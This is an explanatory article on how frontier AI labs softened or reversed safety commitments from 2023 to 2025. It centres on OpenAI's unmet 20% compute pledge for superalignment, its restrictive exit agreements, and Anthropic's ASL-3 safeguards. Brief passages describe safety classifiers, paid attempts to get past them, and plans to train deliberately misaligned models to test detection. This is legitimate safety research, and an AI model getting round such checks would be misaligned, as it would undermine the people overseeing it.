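# Safety commitments that frontier AI labs softened or reversed, 2023 to 2025

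## What the labs promised and the ways a promise can fail

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Between 2023 and 2025 these companies made many safety commitments. A commitment here is a public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, whether or not any law enforces it. The companies kept some commitments and did not fully keep others. Seven cases at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have enough of a public record to trace from the first wording to the outcome.

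Labs still make such promises. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same.

### Why companies promised anything

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and investment in similar products surged. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that critics, activists and governments warned of misuse, including faked videos of politicians, and that many called for international standards. Companies needed the public to trust their products. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which seven companies agreed to that July, gives public confidence as one reason for testing models before release. Stelling and colleagues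 cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public assessment particularly when it affects their hiring or their dealings with regulators.

The companies intended the White House commitments to last until laws on the same subjects came into force. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note, treated them as a source of some accountability until binding rules arrived. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted its safety policy to make its own staff finish safeguards on time, to draw competitors into a "race to the top", and perhaps to inform later laws.

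Companies may also have hoped to avoid regulation, but that is harder to establish because few would put it in writing. Voluntary promises could certainly take the place of a law. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

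### What they promised

Some promises committed resources, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Other promises restricted what AI could be used for. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its models for military work.

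Another group of promises concerns openness. Labs promised to publish a report with each major model, usually called a system card or model card, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks. OpenAI's restrictive agreements with departing employees also matter for openness, because outsiders learn what happens inside a lab partly from former staff.

Other commitments set thresholds. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and OpenAI tied model releases to measured levels of danger in a framework it rewrote in 2025.

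Companies also made promises directly to governments. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly. Two later cases depend partly on what companies told governments, so the wording of the two main agreements matters.

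### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) sets out. The companies would:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
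2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they should be used;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
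8. build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A promise to be "working toward" something is hard to break. The sixth is much firmer, because it requires a report for every significant public release within scope, and the report must include the safety evaluations, except for details too dangerous to publish. However, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, which is the more natural reading, nearly every flagship model since then falls within scope.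 If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company could argue that a model that only matches its rivals' best needs no report.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and xAI, which was not among the White House seven. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

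AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to describe in advance what they would do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They reaffirmed most of the White House list, including public reporting, so xAI accepted in Seoul most of what OpenAI and Google had accepted the year before. The Seoul commitments also cover more models than the White House list, because a model that only matches the most advanced ones counts as frontier AI.

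The promise to halt is the strongest promise in either agreement, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A lab could in principle comply by setting the threshold high. The main check on this is a requirement to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations.

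### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

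Most of what the labs promised rests on the if-then commitment, in which a company says that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or stop until it does. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before, saw it as a compromise in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his view, people who expect dangerous AI soon get real protections soon, while people who think it is decades away agree to little more than running some tests.

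When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the danger at issue was that a model might give expert advice to someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon.

Labs can't test for that directly. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, would give determined novices some equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Labs instead mostly use quick tests of whether the model can answer hard questions in biology and chemistry. These tests are easier than building a weapon, so a poor score is good evidence that the model is safe, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger because building a weapon takes more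 than knowing the answers.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had stayed below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule the danger out. Its policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was too close to the threshold to be sure.

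Anthropic moved from AI Safety Level 2 to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next of its numbered sets of safeguards. Its report *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the changes. Separate AI classifiers scanned users' inputs and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. The company paid outsiders to look for ways past the classifiers. More than a hundred security controls protected the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the system, which makes a file as large as the weights slow to steal.

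If the safeguards had not been ready, the policy then in force, which METR quotes, would have let Anthropic use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do so, the policy required it to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights, and not to train any model of comparable ability in the meantime.

In the Opus 4 case, the commitment worked roughly as its designers intended. Its weakness was that the trigger depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own model, and the evidence could have supported either answer. Anthropic later conceded that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected.

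### Five ways a promise gives way

A commitment is *unmet* when the company never carries it out, and *late* when it does so after the promised date. Lateness can be trivial; Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Many promises have no date, and without one the two failures cannot be told apart. As of April 2024, three of the four developers had not provided the testing access promised at Bletchley, so the commitment was unmet; if they provided access afterwards, it would be late.

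A commitment is *narrowed* when the company keeps it but reduces its scope. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard previously had to stop sophisticated insiders unless they worked for a state. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders. A commitment becomes *conditional* when it depends on what others do. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, a provision absent from version 2.0.

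A *withdrawn* commitment is one that has been deleted. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included a commitment to have external teams test its safeguards, but by August Stelling and colleagues could find no such commitment. The same revision changed "would" to "may" in several places. Such edits are hard to classify because they look like narrowing, since the text still covers the subject, but a company that says it "may" notify the police of an imminent threat has not committed to doing so.

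### Revising a promise and breaking it

A company breaks a commitment when it violates the wording in force at the time. If it changes the wording first, it has revised the commitment, which nearly every framework allows. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have a clause on updates. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same term for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had gone through nine versions by July 2026. Microsoft's framework states that scientific advances may make existing requirements unnecessary as well as add new ones.

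Labs can have decent reasons for revising a commitment. The science of testing models is young, and a rule from 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow in practice. The institute also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

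A promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise it. Readers may also have missed the terms that allowed revision. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by someone then working at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically flagged that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But the post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not undo.

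Signatories of the Seoul text accepted that their approaches might evolve, and promised to provide public updates, including their reasons, if that happened. A signatory can therefore weaken its framework and still keep that part of the agreement by explaining why, but doing so silently breaks it, even if the signatory's own framework permits any change.

Each case therefore raises four questions: what the original wording required, whether the company announced the change, what reason it gave, and whether the replacement is weaker.

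*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a way to answer the second and fourth questions. A replacement commitment can be weaker in its scope, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds them, what they must disclose, or what follows from a bad result. Zhu counts a change as announced if a reader of the company's own account would learn that this commitment changed and in which direction, as partly announced if the account only points to the general area, and as silent if it does neither, whatever the company's motive. Across eight revisions that companies had explained in some form, Zhu classed 30% of the material changes as silent and another 34% as partly announced. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

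Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 referred to acceleration "from historical rates". The new wording is weaker for outsiders because it drops both the number and the years they could measure against. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which disclosed a change but, if anything, suggested that the wording had become more precise. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this and similar edits. However, the 2x figure was only ever an example, and the company's internal test may not have changed.

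Readers can compare successive versions of a framework, but OpenAI's pledge of computing power was a single announcement with no procedure for revising it. For that pledge, they have to compare what the company said with what it did.

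## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power for alignment research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, a research group set up to work out how people could keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The company wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI also promised the work a fifth of its computing power, mostly specialised chips that it uses to train and run its models.

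OpenAI announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which words it in two ways. In the opening paragraph, the company says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute.

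Read alone, the opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement suggests that the new team would get a fifth of the company's computing power. The longer version leaves open when the compute would arrive and how much of it would go to other teams. People mostly repeated the short version. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

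OpenAI called its four-year research goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. It attached no such warning to the compute pledge, which covered computing power it already had or had arranged to get.

### What the compute was for

The usual ways of aligning a model depend on people judging its answers. OpenAI expected these methods to fail once models could do work that people could not check. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to align more capable systems.

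To get that far, the team needed a training method in which AI systems help people assess the work of other AI systems. It then had to search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internals. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. This work involves a lot of training and running models, so a shortage of chips would limit the research.

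The pledge also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked about endowing a prize but in the spring of 2023 began to argue for an in-house team instead. They put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool".

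Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one, according to Leike's posts at the time. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, inviting machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply. It is hard to say how many people came or stayed because of the compute, but researchers choosing between employers would have had good reason to care about it.

### What the team received

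The first detailed account came from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute. Instead, the team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and the team's share never came close to 20%.

Researchers who needed more chips between budget meetings could ask for what OpenAI called "flex" compute. Fortune's sources said senior staff routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the equity that OpenAI's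 exit terms put at risk.

Kahn did not give a figure for the team's share. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team got between 1 and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the four were counting chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips do less work.

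The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but Zvi quotes the denial directly after the claim about hardware, so it is unclear whether the company also disputes the 1 to 2% figure.

Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is the most damaging claim in either investigation because it suggests that at least one senior executive did not expect OpenAI to keep its promise. But it is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and Murati may have been giving her own opinion rather than company policy.

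The two investigations agree, so it is quite likely that the team got far less than the pledged 20%. However, the investigations are not fully independent. The team had only about 25 members when it closed, so some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. The sources also wanted more compute, and the executives who turned them down have not given their side.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. People trying to supervise a superintelligence would be in the position of the weaker model. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

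### When the shortage began

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and delivered the news. Most of the staff rebelled, the company soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this. They believed Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to secure the team's share.

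Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts could be true, since the shortage could have worsened between summer and winter. The timing matters mainly for explaining what went wrong. If the trouble began in November, the promise depended on one person and failed when he fell out with the leadership. If it began in July, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise. Murati's reported remark fits the second explanation better.

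Zvi goes further and argues that the pledge "was always fake", but the evidence for that is weaker. A company could sincerely announce a number without working out who would give up the chips, and then find that nobody wanted to. Not having a plan would be careless, given how much OpenAI said was at stake, but it does not show that Altman or anyone else meant to mislead people in July 2023.

### The resignations

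Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Leike resigned within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 17 May 2024).

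Leike also wrote that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made it harder and harder to do the research. Unlike Fortune's sources, he complained under his own name, but he gave no percentage and did not mention the 20% pledge.

A little over ten months into the four-year programme, OpenAI told the rest of the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work in the company.

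Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was building. There is a reasonable case for that approach, because researchers can learn more from an existing system than from a hypothetical one. But OpenAI had argued the opposite ten months earlier, saying that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that it needed new breakthroughs.

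### What 20% could mean

One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. On the first reading, the company pledged 20 units a year, or 80 over the four years. On the second, it pledged 5 units a year, or 20 in total. On the third, it also pledged 20 units in total, but would provide only 1 or 2 in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the last.

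OpenAI kept adding chips after July 2023, so any fixed number of units became a smaller share of its total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fleet tripled to 300 units a year. An allocation of 1 to 2% of that fleet would be 3 to 6 units a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed per year, as % of S | Same amount as % of a fleet three times as large | Would 1 to 2% of the larger fleet be enough? |
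|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of S every year | 20% | 6.7% | No |
| 5% of S every year | 5% | 1.7% | Only near the top of the range |
| Most in year four: years one to three | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% | Yes |
| Most in year four: the fourth year | 14–17% | 4.7–5.7% | No |

The reported allocation therefore falls clearly short of the pledge under the first reading, even if the fleet had more than tripled. For 2% of its compute to equal 20 units, OpenAI would have needed a fleet ten times the size of the one it had in July 2023.

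The second reading is closer. At 2%, the team would get its 5 units a year if the fleet had grown to 2.5 times its original size. At 1%, the fleet would have to be five times its original size. With no growth, 1 to 2% would be only 1 or 2 units. Only growth during the team's existence counts, and the team lasted less than a year.

Under the third interpretation, 1 to 2% was enough to meet the pledge while the team existed, because most of the promised compute would not be due until the fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027.

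Fortune's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Because they used that fixed baseline, the fleet's later growth doesn't affect their claim. Their account is consistent with the New Yorker figure, since 3 to 6 units out of an original 100 is far below 20. However, it rules out only the first reading, because the same statement would also be true of a team with 5 units a year.

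The first reading is the most natural for the announcement's opening paragraph, but the longer wording fits the other two at least as well. The third is hard to believe as OpenAI's plan. If the company had meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, Murati could have told Leike to wait, and there would have been little reason to leave the team guessing. OpenAI also closed the team in the first year.

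### OpenAI's defence

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman and asked first whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman posted the next day that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

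OpenAI's point about the team is fair, because the announcement said that many teams would contribute. Compute that other groups spent on aligning superintelligence should therefore count towards the total, so the Superalignment team's 1 to 2% cannot by itself prove that OpenAI broke the longer version of the promise.

The defence is weaker on what the compute was for. OpenAI originally pledged it to aligning superintelligence, and described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category. It could include stopping a chatbot from helping with malware, which is useful but which the company also needs to do to sell its products. If such work counts, OpenAI could reach 20% without using any more compute to align superintelligence.

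Altman's version also leaves out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, this makes the promise larger, because a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources is far more than a fifth of what it had in July 2023. Altman probably worded it loosely, since Kwon's letter limited the pledge to compute the company had already secured.

Altman presented the new wording as a repetition of the old one. By Zhu's test for revisions, this was a silent change, because someone who read only the post would not learn that the purpose of the compute had broadened. In the terms used for the other cases, OpenAI left its promise to the Superalignment team unmet and narrowed its promise about superintelligence alignment as a whole. It may still be keeping the broader promise. The senators had asked how it was doing so, but neither Altman's post nor the reply, as NDTV reported it, included a breakdown that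 anyone could check.

### What has come out in court

Two former OpenAI employees testified about its safety work in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

Sutskever told the court that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team, said the company came to focus less on research and more on products while she was there. Under cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that AI development needed massive amounts of compute, such as that provided through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said it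 was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Neither of these reports includes a figure for the Superalignment team's share. The trial was unlikely to produce one, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The outcome is weak evidence either way about whether the company kept its compute pledge.

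Florida sued OpenAI and Altman the following month, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI dedicated only 1 to 2% of its computing power to alignment. It takes the figure from The New Yorker, so it adds no new evidence, and it wrongly dates the pledge to 2022. It also quotes, again from the magazine, an email in which Leike told the board that OpenAI put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

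The best evidence would be OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 onwards. These would show how much compute the Superalignment team had, how much other teams used on the same problem, and whether OpenAI had scheduled more for later years.

### What became of the later safety teams

After the Superalignment team ended, some of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher interviewed in August 2024 for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He estimated that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on AGI safety. Those who left included John Schulman, another cofounder. Kokotajlo thought they were individuals "giving up" rather than a coordinated protest, though he could not speak for all of them.

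OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 to advise on critical decisions across its projects. In August the company appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". OpenAI also still had staff working on the safety of its current models. A committee can delay a risky release, but it does not replace researchers working on how to control future systems.

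Some prominent researchers would not consider this much of a loss. In 2024, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that AGI was decades away and that people worried about it were exaggerating the danger. OpenAI could not easily use that argument to excuse its conduct, because when it announced the Superalignment team it said that superintelligence might arrive this decade and could lead to human extinction.

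At the end of 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell had worked on the team, and she and her colleagues were particularly concerned about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. OpenAI offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. She testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did such work. The Mendocino Voice reports her as saying that the Superalignment team ended at about the same time, but reports from May 2024 are more reliable on that date.

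By April 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of AI catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confused reply is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers work on. Altman gave a more considered but also vague answer, telling the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

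## OpenAI's restrictive agreements with departing employees

Fortune's anonymous sources were worried about OpenAI's exit terms. To keep the equity they had already earned as part of their pay, departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI, and they could not tell anyone about the promise. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) made the terms public on 17 May 2024, the same day Jan Leike explained his resignation.

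OpenAI had never specifically promised to let former staff speak freely, so the agreements did not break a commitment in the way the compute shortfall may have. But OpenAI presented itself as transparent and accountable, and in July 2023 it told the White House that it would work toward sharing information about risks and would report on its models' limits. The agreements matter because they discouraged former staff from telling outsiders whether it was doing so. Unlike most of the other cases, this one ended with the company's conduct closer to its stated values, because OpenAI dropped the terms within a week of the first article.

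### How the agreements worked

Silicon Valley start-ups often pay employees mostly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages as they work. Employees think of vested equity much like salary they have already received, according to a second investigation that May by Vox, the news site that published Piper's reporting. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents for the investigation.

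Because OpenAI was private, its current and former employees could not sell their equity on the stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell shares. Someone could therefore hold equity worth millions of dollars on paper without being able to turn any of it into cash.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a "general release". A release is normally an agreement not to sue, but this one also contained a non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the clause, in which signatories agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A disparaging statement, unlike a defamatory one, can be true, so on a strict reading the clause covered accurate criticism. It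 had no end date, and anyone who broke it was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

Another clause required signatories to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential" forever. Former employees therefore could not explain that a contract kept them silent, and outsiders could easily assume they had no complaints.

The incorporation documents for the company that held OpenAI employees' equity gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

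One former employee refused the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. The incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in these sales. They also allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

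### One employee's choice

Suppose a safety researcher leaves OpenAI with $2 million in vested equity and $200,000 in savings (both figures are invented) and wants to publish an article about how the company handles risk.

If the researcher signs, they keep the $2 million and may be able to sell some of it at the next tender offer. Publishing the article would then breach the contract. If OpenAI persuaded a court that the article had cost it a $10 million investment, the damages would far exceed what the researcher owns.

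If the researcher refuses to sign, publishing the article breaks no promise about criticism, though it still cannot include trade secrets. But OpenAI might cancel the researcher's $2 million in equity. Even if the researcher thinks the chance of that is only 10%, the expected loss is $200,000, as much as all the researcher's savings. At 50%, it is $1 million. If OpenAI only bars the researcher from tender offers, the equity is still worth $2 million on paper, but there may be no way to sell it for years.

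OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so the chance of losing it may have been close to zero. A departing researcher would have had trouble finding that out in a week, because the people who knew most about the threat to cancel equity were former employees, and those who had signed the agreement could not discuss it. The secrecy clause therefore made the threat more effective, whether or not OpenAI ever intended to carry it out.

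Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement in April 2024, though he believed that refusing meant giving up his equity, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI".

Most departing employees probably signed the agreements. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 might have done so, but it based that figure on a list of former staff without confirming who had signed. The list included people who had gone on to work at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, where the job included assessing OpenAI's models.

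It is less clear how much criticism the clause prevented. In a reply to the post, a former employee who had moved to METR said that the possible financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought people stayed quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power over researchers who want to work with them, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. This is one person's account, but it suggests that many insiders would still be reluctant to speak if non-disparagement clauses were removed.

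### What Altman knew

After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman posted an apology the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

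The second investigation cast doubt on these accounts. Vox found that Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and that all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon's signature was on a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI did not say whether the documents contradicted Altman's statement.

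Altman's signature shows that he approved the terms, but not that he read them. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared, and he may have remembered nothing about this one. But the power to take back equity appeared in several passages and is unusual enough that someone would normally have pointed it out to him. Kwon's case is harder to explain, because the letter he signed left little doubt about what departing employees stood to lose.

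Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an April 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit. Markov said Altman had directly lied to employees about his knowledge of and involvement in OpenAI's practices. The declaration adds to the doubts about Altman's statement but doesn't settle them, because it is one person's account and Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

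### How far the reversal went

On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. It said it was "incredibly sorry" that it had not changed the language sooner.

According to replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI wrote to some former staff that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", and to others that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause and from a ban on recruiting its staff. The first version covers the whole agreement but only states an intention, which OpenAI could change. The second is a firmer release, but it left the secrecy clause in place. One recipient realised that he was still not allowed to mention the non-disparagement clause, and had to ask OpenAI's human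 resources department for permission. The former employee at METR pointed out that, under the original agreement, only a document signed by both sides could change its terms, so the legal effect of an email was uncertain.

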